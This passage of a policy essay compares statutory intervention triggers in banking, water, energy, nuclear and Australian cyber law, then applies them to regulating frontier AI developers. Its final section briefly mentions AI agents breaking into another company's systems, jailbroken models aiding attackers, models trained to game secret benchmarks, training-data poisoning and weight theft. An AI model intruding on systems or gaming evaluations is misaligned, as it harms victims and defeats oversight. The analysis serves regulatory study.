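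The amendment changes which procedure authorities should choose when resolution and ordinary insolvency would work equally well. According to Freshfields' *New Resolution Rules for EU Banks* (2026), if insolvency would put any of resolution's aims at risk, authorities may reject resolution only when insolvency would achieve those aims more effectively. For a failing regional bank whose depositors would be equally well protected under either procedure, the old test favoured insolvency, while the new one favours resolution. The trigger still depends on officials' judgement, but they now have less room to use that judgement to decline resolution. Member states have until 11 May 2028 to put the directive into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*.

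### Votes, findings and a day in court

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crisis, covers financial companies whose collapse could damage the whole system. It divides the decision to take over such a company among several institutions. For most companies, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must first recommend a takeover in writing. The recommendation must, among other things, assess whether a private solution is likely and explain why ordinary bankruptcy would be inappropriate. For a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC.

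The Treasury Secretary then consults the President and must make seven findings. Under section 5383 of the U.S. Code, these include that the company is "in default or in danger of default", that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no viable private alternative exists. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a company is in default or in danger of default when bankruptcy is likely, losses will wipe out its capital, its debts exceed its assets, or it cannot pay its debts in the normal course of business. If the Secretary makes all seven findings, the law requires action.

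A company that objects gets a confidential hearing before a federal court in Washington. The judge decides whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in concluding that the company is a financial company and is in default or danger of default. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the government wins automatically. The company can appeal, but no court may suspend the takeover during the appeal.

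The judge therefore reviews only two of the seven findings, which do not include the threat to financial stability. For that broader judgement, Congress relied on requiring several bodies to agree beforehand. This protects a company against one official acting alone, but less so if all the agencies share the same mistaken fear. There is also little record to judge this safeguard by, since the government had still never used Title II when several American banks failed in 2023.

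### Prompt corrective action in the 2008 crisis

Prompt corrective action had its first serious test in the wave of bank failures that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks when the period ended, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had clearly recovered.

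GAO also compared the 270 with 25 banks that failed without entering the process. The two groups caused similar losses relative to their assets. This gives little support to the claim that the system saved money, but it does not prove that the system was useless, because the 25 were generally larger banks and nobody can observe what the 270 would have cost if regulators had waited longer. The comparison also leaves out any banks that raised capital early to stay out of the lower categories, which regulators said was a benefit of the system.

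Forbearance seems to have persisted mainly before the compulsory steps began. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that regulators had applied prompt corrective action appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn limited its effect (Federal Reserve OIG 2011). GAO found much more delay at the earlier stage. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average, yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalised.

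Capital falls late because it shrinks only when the bank records a loss, which may be months after a borrower starts to struggle. GAO tested other measures and found that loan quality and liquidity (ready access to cash) helped to predict failure and were better at identifying the banks that failed without entering the process. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and they generally agreed. In December 2011 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, told Congress about further changes that it could consider, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). Regulators have since raised the tier 1 thresholds and added the common equity test, but the five categories still measure only capital.

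### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without first becoming undercapitalised. At the end of 2022 its parent company had reported a common equity ratio of about 12 per cent, almost twice the level required of a well-capitalised bank.

The bank had taken large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the market value of those bonds fell. Accounting rules let the bank record bonds it planned to hold to maturity at roughly their purchase price. Capital rules also let a bank of its size ignore unrealised losses on bonds it might sell sooner. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to keep were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, while the parent company's equity was about $16 billion. The reported capital ratio was correct under the rules, but it did not reflect how little equity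 would be left if the bank had to sell its bonds.

On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for some $100 billion more on the morning of 10 March. Most held far more than the insured limit of $250,000, so they had good reason to withdraw their money. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning under its own powers, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency. Because the closure came only two days after the announcement, a 90-day deadline would not have helped even if it had started to run.

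Supervisors had seen some of the bank's problems. In its own review, published that April, the Federal Reserve counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings and concluded that its staff had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix the problems. As in the earlier crisis, regulators delayed while the law still let them choose when to act.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse also reported a common equity ratio of about 14 per cent at the end of 2022, after customers had withdrawn enormous sums. Swiss law already allowed the financial regulator, FINMA, to put a failing bank through resolution. In March 2023 the government instead arranged a takeover by UBS, using emergency ordinances based on its constitutional power to protect the country from serious disruption.

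Officials feared that resolving a global bank in nervous markets would spread the panic. They also wanted powers that the ordinary statutes lacked. No law yet provided for a state guarantee of very large central-bank loans to such a bank, and a merger normally required a shareholder vote. The ordinances provided for the guarantee and allowed a merger without the vote. They also authorised FINMA to order the write-down of bonds with a face value of about 16 billion francs, which investors had bought knowing that they could lose everything in defined events.

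The bondholders sued, and in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-down lacked a sufficient legal basis. It found that the event defined in the bond contracts had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's help had supplied cash rather than capital. It also held that the relevant part of the emergency ordinance was unconstitutional. FINMA said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

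The healthy capital ratio gave little warning while customers were leaving, and it later helped the bondholders argue that FINMA had gone too far. If a legislature chooses the wrong variable for a trigger, officials may have to choose between waiting and acting on doubtful authority.

### What a measured trigger needs

A measured trigger requires regulators and companies to agree on what they are measuring. Banks have shared accounting rules for capital, but AI developers have no comparable measure. Even an established measure reflects policy choices, as the treatment of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds shows. If Congress fixes a threshold but lets regulators decide what counts towards it, regulators can weaken the trigger without changing the number.

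Regulators also need figures often enough to act on them. Banks generally report every quarter, and GAO found that nearly half of the banks that failed after going through prompt corrective action had been undercapitalised for two quarters or fewer. Quarterly figures may be adequate for tracking loans that go bad over a year, but they are too infrequent for detecting a two-day run.

Finally, the variable has to change before the harm occurs. An earlier signal will produce more false alarms, because some banks with bad loans or little cash would have recovered without help. This is a good reason to attach modest orders, such as a limit on growth, to early signals and reserve receivership for stronger evidence. The capital categories already escalate this way, but they start too late.

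## Service-failure and emergency triggers in water, energy, nuclear and cyber security law

Capital ratios are a poor guide to whether a water company can maintain supply. A company with sound finances may neglect its pipes, and heavy debt does not always stop a company from delivering clean water. Laws on essential services therefore also use other triggers, such as a serious failure by the provider or an emergency that may be nobody's fault.

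### Special administration of water companies

In England and Wales most water companies are private regional monopolies, so households cannot switch if theirs fails. Special administration puts the service first, whereas an ordinary administrator works mainly for the creditors, who might do better if the business were cut back or broken up. PwC's *Water Industry Special Administration Process* describes special administration as the ultimate enforcement tool for protecting consumers when a water company is in financial distress.

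Section 24 of the UK Parliament's *Water Industry Act 1991* (1991) gives five grounds for putting a regional water company into special administration:

- It has broken, or is likely to break, a principal duty so seriously that it should not keep its appointment as the area's supplier.
- It has broken, or is likely to break, an enforcement order just as seriously.
- It is unable to pay its debts, or is likely to be.
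- After an official investigation, the minister certifies that a petition to wind it up would be appropriate if it were an ordinary company, and winding it up would be just and equitable.
- It is unable or unwilling to cooperate adequately with arrangements for another company to replace it.

The principal duties are to maintain an efficient water supply system and to provide sewers that drain the area effectively. The first two grounds therefore concern service, but each has an exception. A breach of duty does not count as a ground for removing the company if officials have served notice under section 19 that they will not take enforcement action over it, for instance because the company has promised to fix it. An enforcement order does not count while the company is challenging it in court.

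Only the Secretary of State, or the regulator Ofwat with the Secretary of State's consent, can petition under section 24. The High Court must be satisfied that at least one ground exists, and even then it "may" make the order but does not have to. A judge therefore makes the finding before the state takes control, whereas the officers in Reading closed the restaurant before going to court.

The administrator must keep water and sewerage services running and transfer the business to a new owner as a going concern. Since 2024 the law has also allowed the administrator to rescue the company itself. Clifford Chance's *Water Industry Companies Special Administration Regime* (2024) explains that the changes also let the administrator move the business into a subsidiary to attract buyers, and expressly recognise the priority of government funding.

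### Bulb and Thames Water

No water company had entered special administration by the end of 2025, so the best evidence comes from energy, where the Energy Act 2011 created a similar procedure. When a small energy supplier fails, the regulator Ofgem normally transfers its customers to a rival. Bulb had about 1.5 million customers when it failed in November 2021, after wholesale prices rose far above what the official price cap let it charge. Any rival that took on all of them would have had to buy their energy at the same high prices. With the minister's consent, Ofgem applied for a special administration order, and the High Court granted it on 24 November, two days after Bulb announced it was heading for special administration.

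The 2011 Act required the administrators to continue supplies at the lowest reasonably practicable cost and to end the need for the order by rescuing the company or transferring its business. Households kept their gas and electricity throughout, and Octopus Energy took over the business in December 2022.

Estimates of the public cost varied widely because the government had taken on Bulb's exposure to energy prices and had decided not to let the administrators buy energy in advance at fixed prices. In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, put the cost at £6.5 billion. Wholesale prices then fell, and in March 2023 the National Audit Office reported that the government had provided about £3 billion but expected a final cost of £246 million. Octopus announced in September 2024 that it had repaid nearly £3 billion.

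Bulb was clearly insolvent, but officials can wait a long time when a company is only close to failure, as they did with Thames Water, which serves about 16 million people. In early 2025 Thames told the High Court that without a new loan it would run out of cash in late March. That forecast might have allowed ministers to petition for special administration on the third ground, but they did not, and the court approved emergency borrowing of up to £3 billion. In June the investment firm KKR withdrew from a plan to put new money into the company. The government then hired advisers to prepare for special administration, but still preferred a private rescue. At the end of 2025 Thames was still negotiating with its creditors, and neither ministers nor Ofwat had petitioned.

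Waiting may have spared taxpayers the expense of another special administration like Bulb's, but it left a heavily indebted company responsible for repairing its sewers. Ministers did not have to defend their choice in court, because a judge has discretion under section 24 only once officials apply for a special administration order. The UK Parliament has since reduced the financial reason to wait. The bill that became the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 included a power for ministers to change water companies' appointment conditions to recover losses from a special administration. Customers would probably cover those losses through their water charges.

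### Running a nuclear plant without its operator

Revoking a company's licence can deprive the public of something it depends on. Section 188 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 addresses this problem for nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may revoke a plant's licence if, for example, the holder lied in its application or broke the licence's terms. If the commission then finds that "the public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep operating, it may take possession of the plant and have it operated. It must first consult the agency that regulates the utility. The commission may keep the plant running for as long as it judges necessary, or until a new licence takes effect, and the government must pay just compensation for using the plant.

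Section 188 separates the operator's fitness from the public's need for the plant. Without this separation, an unsafe operator could argue that revoking its licence would cause a power shortage. The commission can revoke a licence only on listed grounds, but it has broad discretion to decide whether "public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running.

Section 108 applies in war or national emergency and requires no fault by the operator. Once Congress has declared either, the commission may suspend licences, recover nuclear material, or enter a plant and operate it, if it judges the step necessary to "the common defense and security". The government must pay just compensation for damage caused by recovering material or operating a plant, but the section provides none for a suspension.

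The commission has broad judgement under section 108, but on the section's wording only Congress can declare the emergency, not the commission or the President. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, whereas Congress last declared war in 1942. The commission is not known to have run a commercial power reactor under either section, so there is no precedent for how it would find the staff or calculate the compensation.

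### Australia's conditions for a serious incident

A cyberattack can spread before a legislature can be recalled. Part 3A of the Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) therefore leaves the decision to intervene to the Minister for Home Affairs, but sets an unusually long series of conditions. It protects critical infrastructure in sectors such as electricity, ports, banking and data storage.

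Suppose criminals lock the computers that schedule containers at a major port. First, the minister must be satisfied that an incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent. A general worry about the port's security would not be enough. Second, the incident must have affected, be affecting or be likely to affect the availability, integrity or reliability of a critical asset, or the confidentiality of its information (a "relevant impact"). The locked computers clearly meet both conditions.

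The third condition is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. A day's delay to some containers would probably not meet this condition, but a port closure long enough to empty pharmacies might. An incident connected with a formally declared national emergency can qualify without meeting it. In either case, the minister must also be satisfied that no existing federal or state regulatory system could provide "a practical and effective response", so Part 3A is unavailable if the port regulator can deal with the problem in time.

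Meeting these conditions opens up three grades of intervention, and the higher grades have more conditions of their own.

| Intervention | Further conditions | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | It is likely to help the response, proportionate and technically feasible | The head of the department demands information from the company |
| Action direction | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | The head of the department orders the company to do something or refrain from it |
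| Intervention request | The incident is a cyber incident, an action direction would not be an effective response, the companies responsible are unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the request is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, works on the company's computers itself |

If the port operator is already restoring its systems competently, officials can ask what is happening but cannot tell it what to do. If the operator refuses to disconnect an infected network, the minister can authorise an order to disconnect it. In judging whether the order is proportionate, the minister must consider its effect on the operator's activities and on the port. Disobeying the order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the operator took all reasonable steps to comply.

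The agency can step in only if such an order would not be effective and the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister both agree. The Act limits the agency to a closed list of acts, such as examining a computer, altering or deleting a program and disconnecting a machine. The agency may not attack the criminals in return. Police may use reasonable force against property to help the agency enter, but the power does not authorise force against people.

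The Home Affairs Minister must make the decision personally. For the two higher grades, the minister must first consult the company and give it 24 hours to comment on a draft, unless the delay would frustrate the response. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the minister must revoke it sooner if it is no longer needed. The minister may issue a new one in the same terms as soon as it expires. The Act does not limit how many can be issued in succession, but the minister must consider how many there have already been. Afterwards, the department must report any directions or requests to Parliament's intelligence committee.

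These conditions depend on what the minister "is satisfied" of, so their strength depends partly on who can review the minister's reasoning. Australia's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021*, which introduced Part 3A, also added decisions under that Part to a schedule of the country's main judicial review statute. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, this exempts them from review under that statute. A company can still challenge a decision through the courts' constitutional jurisdiction, but that route is more complicated.

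Part 3A originally covered only cyber incidents. Since the amendments of November 2024, according to Conventus Law, the government can use its assistance powers in any type of incident, which could include a flood or physical sabotage. The top grade of these powers is still confined to cyber incidents, so the agency cannot take over a port's computers because of a cyclone. The Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention) Act 2024*, which made these amendments, also clarified that a critical asset can include the systems that store its important business data.

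No use of Part 3A was publicly known when Parliament widened it, so there was no evidence that the original conditions had been too strict in practice. However, iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"* reports that an independent review by Jill Slay, delivered in February 2026, found a pervasive perception that the Act as a whole lacked teeth. Slay mainly criticised companies that treated compliance as paperwork, and she recommended more enforcement.

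The government also plans to relax the limits on section 32, which lets the minister direct a company to deal with a security risk even when no incident has occurred. At present the minister cannot use this power if another regulatory system could eliminate or reduce the risk. The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* proposes that the minister would only have to consider whether another system could deal with the risk more effectively. The department argues that other systems may be too slow or unsuited to security threats. Some of those consulted reasonably saw the existing test as an important safeguard. At present a company can argue that the minister had no power to act because another regulator could have handled the problem. After the change it would have to argue that the minister failed to consider that possibility,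 which the government could usually disprove with a well-drafted memorandum.

### The Campbell coal plant

Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act, enacted in 1935, has far fewer conditions. In wartime, or when the Energy Secretary determines that "an emergency exists", the Energy Department may order power plants to generate electricity and companies to connect their facilities. The emergency can arise from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage (of electricity, fuel, water, or generating or transmission facilities) or "other causes". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, this gives the department broad discretion to order almost any temporary change to the electricity system.

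For decades officials rarely used this discretion. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short-term crisis such as a hurricane or extreme heat. It also counts 61 in the last two years. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April he directed the department to use section 202(c) to keep plants open where it considered them critical to a region at risk of shortages.

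The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was the first major test. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years arranging to close the ageing coal plant and replace its output. The state's utility regulator and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan. On 23 May 2025, about a week before the planned closure, the department ordered the company and MISO to keep the plant available for 90 days. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) calls the order unprecedented in several ways and puts the losses from the first few months at over $100 million.

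The department then renewed the order repeatedly. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) quotes the August 2025 finding, which declared an emergency in parts of the Midwest because of a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes". This wording comes almost directly from the statute. The department issued a fifth order in May 2026, which ran until 16 August. Michigan Attorney General Nessel challenged it in a *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay*. Section 202(c) limits an order to 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law, but the department may renew it any number of times.

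Officials used the same power over other plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). In December 2025, the department ordered a generating unit at the Craig plant in Colorado to stay available, although a broken valve had already put it out of action. Two of the owners, Tri-State and Platte River (2026), challenged the order in court. Australian law would at least have required officials to consider the valve, because an action direction must be technically feasible.

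### What counts as an emergency

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental organisations challenged the first Campbell order. At the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer argued that the Energy Secretary does not have to wait for a blackout before acting, according to Inside Climate News. This argument is reasonable, because an emergency power is of little use if officials can act only after a blackout. A plant closure is also hard to reverse once the owner has dismissed the staff and dismantled the equipment.

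On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, though not an actual blackout. The risk must also call for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". The department's Campbell order failed this test, and the court vacated it.

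The court reached this reading in three steps. First, it interpreted "emergency" in the text to mean a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action. It then looked at the neighbouring provisions, section 202(a), which helps utilities and states plan together voluntarily, and section 202(b), which allows compulsory federal orders if a state or utility asks for them. Section 202(c) requires no such request and comes last, so the judges inferred that Congress meant it as a last resort. Finally, they considered the division of authority over electricity. States have decided which power plants to build or close for almost a century, and the department's reading would have let it override those decisions whenever it preferred a different mix of plants.

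Howland's *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (2026) reports that the court also warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute". The department's own rules had long described an emergency as an unexpected shortage of supply. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) points out that the department, when it adopted those rules, expressly said that section 202(c) was no substitute for prudent planning by utilities. An agency's definition of its own power does little to restrain it unless someone outside the agency enforces that definition.

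Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'* reported that the ruling did not require the plant to close at once and that the government could seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. Lawsuits over other plants had been waiting for the ruling. In late November, Benesch was still advising energy companies to watch how the department and other courts responded. It was also still undecided who would ultimately pay for the plants.

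### Which clauses constrained officials

Time limits did little to constrain the Energy Department, because the same officials could renew an order on much the same finding. The first Campbell order expired more than a year before the court ruled on it. Australia's 20-day limit has the same weakness, although the duty to consider earlier authorisations should make a long series of them harder to defend.

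The word "emergency" constrained the department only after judges read into section 202(c) a last-resort condition much like the one Australia wrote into Part 3A. Writing the condition into the statute lets officials and companies know about it before anyone issues an order. Someone independent must still enforce it, so Australia's narrower route to judicial review matters.

Requiring someone else's approval beforehand looks more reliable. Ministers had to persuade a judge before they could put Bulb into special administration, and the case shows that a court can decide quickly when the facts are clear. Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act goes further and requires a declaration from Congress, which may make the power almost unusable in a fast-moving crisis. Part 3A requires two more ministers to agree, which is quicker but a weaker check because all three belong to the same government.

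None of these checks makes officials act when they would rather wait. The Thames Water case suggests that money can influence that choice as much as the legal grounds do, because ministers who petition may have to fund the company, as they did with Bulb. The Energy Department faced no such bill for keeping Campbell open. Doing so had cost $259 million by the time of the ruling, and Consumers Energy was seeking to recover the money from electricity customers in eleven states. Danis (2026), whose institute supported the challengers in court, warned in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that customers would have to pay even if judges overturned the orders. Section 202(c) also protects companies that obey an order from liability if a court later sets it aside. That is fair to a utility with no choice, but it leaves neither the department nor the utility with much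 financial reason to question a doubtful emergency.

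## How frontier AI developers differ from other regulated operators

Officials who stepped in at a frontier AI developer could rely on much less than a court that puts a water company into special administration. The water company's reservoirs stay in place, its engineers know how to operate them, and the Water Industry Act already sets out what the company has to deliver. The table compares a frontier AI developer with a bank, a water company in England or Wales and a US nuclear plant.

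| | Bank | Water company | Nuclear plant | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Licence with conditions | Appointment with conditions | Licence with conditions | Usually none |
| Usual aim of step-in | Protect depositors, then sell or wind down the business | Keep water and sewerage running | Make the plant safe or keep it generating | Stop or restrict a model |
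| Measure of danger | Capital ratios | Duties of supply, ability to pay debts | Engineering limits, for instance on temperature | None agreed |
| Can the main asset leave? | Cash can leave in a day | No | No | Anyone with access can copy the weights and send them abroad |
| Start of the hazard | When it takes deposits | When it supplies customers | When it loads fuel, before it sells power | In training or internal use, before it has a customer |
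| Replacement operator | Another bank or the deposit insurer | An administrator using existing staff | Another nuclear operator | One of a few rivals |
| Owner of essential equipment | Mostly the bank | The company | The plant's owners | Often a cloud company |
| Users and staff | Local for a small bank, worldwide for the largest | One region | Mostly one region | Worldwide |
| State's other interests | Borrows from banks | Few | Promotes nuclear power | Buys and promotes AI |

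Banks are the regulated operators most similar to frontier AI developers. The largest banks operate worldwide, and banks can lose their deposits quickly, as Silicon Valley Bank did. But a bank notices when its cash leaves, while a developer may not find out that someone has stolen a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

### Operating without a licence

Banks, water companies and nuclear operators need official permission to operate, which comes with conditions. A legislature can make a serious breach of those conditions a trigger for intervention, as European banking law and section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act do. Licensing also establishes which companies the power covers and lets inspectors get to know a company before anything goes wrong.

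In the United States and Britain, a company needs no general licence to train or release an AI model. Officials can still have the power to intervene in a business that needs no licence. Most food businesses in England, for example, only have to register, but officers can close any of them. Without a licence, however, the trigger has to be an event or the breach of some separate duty, and officials may know little about the developer when they have to act.

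In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered licences for AI and noted that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already have them. A licence to release a model widely would resemble drug approval. A licence to develop one would apply earlier, and could require the company to protect its weights from theft and assess the risks before each training run. They thought licensing was justified only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm, and that the models of 2023 did not yet seem dangerous enough. That judgement is harder to maintain now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

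### Stopping a model or keeping it running

Special administration keeps a service running, but most proposals for AI aim to take a dangerous model out of use. Stopping a model is simpler than running one, because officials do not need to find a new operator. A legislature might reasonably allow a brief shutdown on less evidence than it would require for a takeover.

Stopping a model causes more disruption as more services come to depend on it. Suppose an electricity network and several hospitals use a model that, after a jailbreak, also helps criminals write attack code. Withdrawing the model protects the criminals' targets but disrupts the network and the hospitals. If the trigger covers only the danger, officials can order the withdrawal without considering the disruption. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the British government has used a similar argument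 against a proposed shutdown power, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported a different criticism, that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology.

A statute could deal with the two risks separately, as section 188 does for nuclear plants. One trigger would cover danger from the model, and another would cover the loss of a service the public needs. Officials could then restrict the model to essential users until those users had a substitute. The partial return of Mythos 5 in June showed that such limited access is feasible.

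### No equivalent of a capital ratio

A bank can calculate its capital ratio and anticipate a breach, but frontier AI developers have no agreed measure of how close a model is to causing serious harm. Training compute is a poor guide, as OpenAI's small but capable o1-mini showed.

The nearest official equivalent comes from Executive Order 14,409, which instructs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

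Keeping the benchmark secret is useful because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a public test. But officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company cannot reliably tell whether its model crosses the threshold. The benchmark also does not measure dangers outside cyber security, such as help with making a biological weapon. Crossing the threshold only brings a model within a voluntary framework, whereas a bank that falls below a capital threshold faces compulsory restrictions.

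A developer's test results can also go out of date while the model's weights stay the same, because people outside the company may make the model more capable. Anderljung and colleagues describe users doing this by connecting a released model to tools, such as a search engine, or by finding better ways to prompt it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous property in its model made a developer subject to regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look. Banks are less able to avoid bad news this way because they must file accounts however bad the figures are. A legislature could likewise require developers to test their models and treat failure to test as a separate trigger for intervention.

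### Acting before release and before copying

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running a copy costs far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta began giving researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on request. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to Anderljung and colleagues. An order to Meta could not have retrieved every copy. Thieves can also take weights before a developer releases a model.

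Unlike a reservoir, an AI model can be copied, so a regulator who acts a month late may find that other people already have it. Statutory triggers for AI developers therefore need to include earlier events, such as an attempted theft or a serious security lapse. Orders issued after a model has been stolen can still be useful, because the developer's own service may reach far more people than a stolen copy, and running a large model requires specialised chips.

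The hazard can also arise before a model has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge mainly during training, when they are hardest to detect. A developer might use a powerful model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets. A trigger tied to release or sale would not cover either case.

Other laws already cover dangers that arise before anything is sold. A nuclear reactor is hazardous once it holds fuel, whether or not its operator sells any power. Anderljung and colleagues give two more American examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, while laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, assess their security and submit to inspections. Inspectors can see an aircraft or count vials, but they cannot recognise a dangerous training run by walking through a data centre and would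 need records from the developer or the owner of the machines.

### Rented machines and scarce operators

Developers often rent computing power because large data centres cost so much to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the companies that rent it out could help regulate their customers. These cloud companies already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their machines. They could probably identify a large training run and estimate how much computing power it used. However, without access to a customer's code and data, they cannot check what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

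A statute could require cloud companies, as well as developers, to supply evidence and obey orders. Officials would then have a way to stop a model if the developer refused to stop it or had lost control of it. The order would need to identify particular machines or accounts, because a cloud company serves many other customers. Cloud companies are not always independent of developers. Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company.

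Renting computing capacity also puts continuity of service at risk. Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, an investment newsletter, reports that OpenAI has committed to lease 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Ohio for 20 years. Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion in guarantees tied to those leases. A developer that could not pay its rent might lose the machines that serve its customers, whereas a water company in financial difficulty still owns its pipes. Any power to keep an AI service running would therefore have to bind the developer's landlord as well as the developer.

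Appointed management of a frontier developer would also require someone able to run the service. Octopus already supplied energy to millions of households, so it could take over Bulb. There are so few frontier developers that a replacement would almost certainly be a competitor, which would gain access to the failed company's trade secrets. Governments could not easily supply the staff themselves, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators without enough expertise may be captured by the industry they oversee. The scarcity of qualified operators is a good reason to reserve appointed management for cases in which the existing managers are unwilling or unable to act, as Australia already does with its stronger cyber powers.

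### Foreign users and the state's own interests

A water company's customers live in its region, but an AI developer's users and staff may live anywhere. The country where the developer is based can give orders to the whole company. A country that mainly imports AI has to base its powers on some other connection, such as the developer's supply of a service to its residents.

In October, the British government proposed a clause that would give it "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the October amendment is meant to help understand AI cyber security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. British inspectors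 cannot forcibly enter an office in California, so the power may depend on how much a company wants to keep its British customers.

Developers might also respond to strict triggers by moving work abroad. A company with a 20-year lease on a data centre in Ohio cannot move the data centre, but it can send a copy of its model weights overseas. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential to preventing such relocation.

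Governments also buy from developers and promote their industry. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, an initiative that uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix software flaws, according to S&P Global. Commerce had been restricting Mythos 5 only two weeks earlier, and the Pentagon was still defending its supply-chain designation of Anthropic in court. Banyan Hill reported that the Energy Department is leasing federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio to the developer of the campus that OpenAI will use.

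Officials may hesitate to stop a model that their own work depends on, and they may be tempted to use a safety power to win a contract dispute. Narrow triggers make that abuse harder because such a dispute would not satisfy them. Hesitation needs a different remedy, such as a mandatory trigger or a finding by a body that neither buys nor promotes AI.

### The case for treating developers like banks

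In other respects, frontier developers resemble companies that governments already supervise closely. There are few of them, and other sectors increasingly rely on them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also needs power, water and telecommunications, so a failure could spread in either direction. Pendleton et al. expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene when a system fails.

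Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing. Regulators can approve each drug because changes at the manufacturer do not usually make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare a widely used AI system to a large bank because an attack on the system, for example through malicious messages hidden in its training data, could disrupt businesses across the economy even if the model had no catastrophic capabilities.

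One proposal for entity-based regulation includes sample text that would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Legislators would choose the duties, which could range from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

This approach would let a trigger refer to the developer's conduct as well as to its models. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from a foreign state, overlook a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety body. Two models, such as a highly capable agent and a weaker model with knowledge of biological threats, can also create a danger that neither creates alone.

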